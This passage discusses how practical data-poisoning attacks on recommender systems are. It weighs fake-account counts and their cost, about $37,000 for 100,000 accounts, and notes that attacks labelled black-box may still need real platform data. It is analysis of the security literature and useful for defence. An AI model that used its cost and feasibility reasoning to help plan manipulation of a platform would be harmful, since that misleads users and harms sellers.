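An attack that needs fake accounts equal to 1% of users may still be practical, although *IndirectAD* notes that people often downplay poisoning because 1% of a large platform is a huge number of accounts. On the platform with 10 million users, 1% is 100,000 accounts, which rules out most small sellers. But the percentage may come from a benchmark, and a seller who wants a few hundred more customers may need far fewer accounts. Even 100,000 surviving accounts would cost only about $37,000 if the recommender learns from clicks, so the number of accounts alone doesn't make an attack unaffordable for a large organization.

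The opposite error is to accept an attack as realistic because the paper calls it black-box. The label often describes only what the attacker knows about the model, and the attack may still need real user data. Huang and Li's single-account attack doesn't need the victim model but needs every rating on the platform. AGAS also needs real data, because its bridge items depend on some real users' histories. *FRAME* lists black-box poisoning attacks that require the real training data separately from those that work with a substitute.
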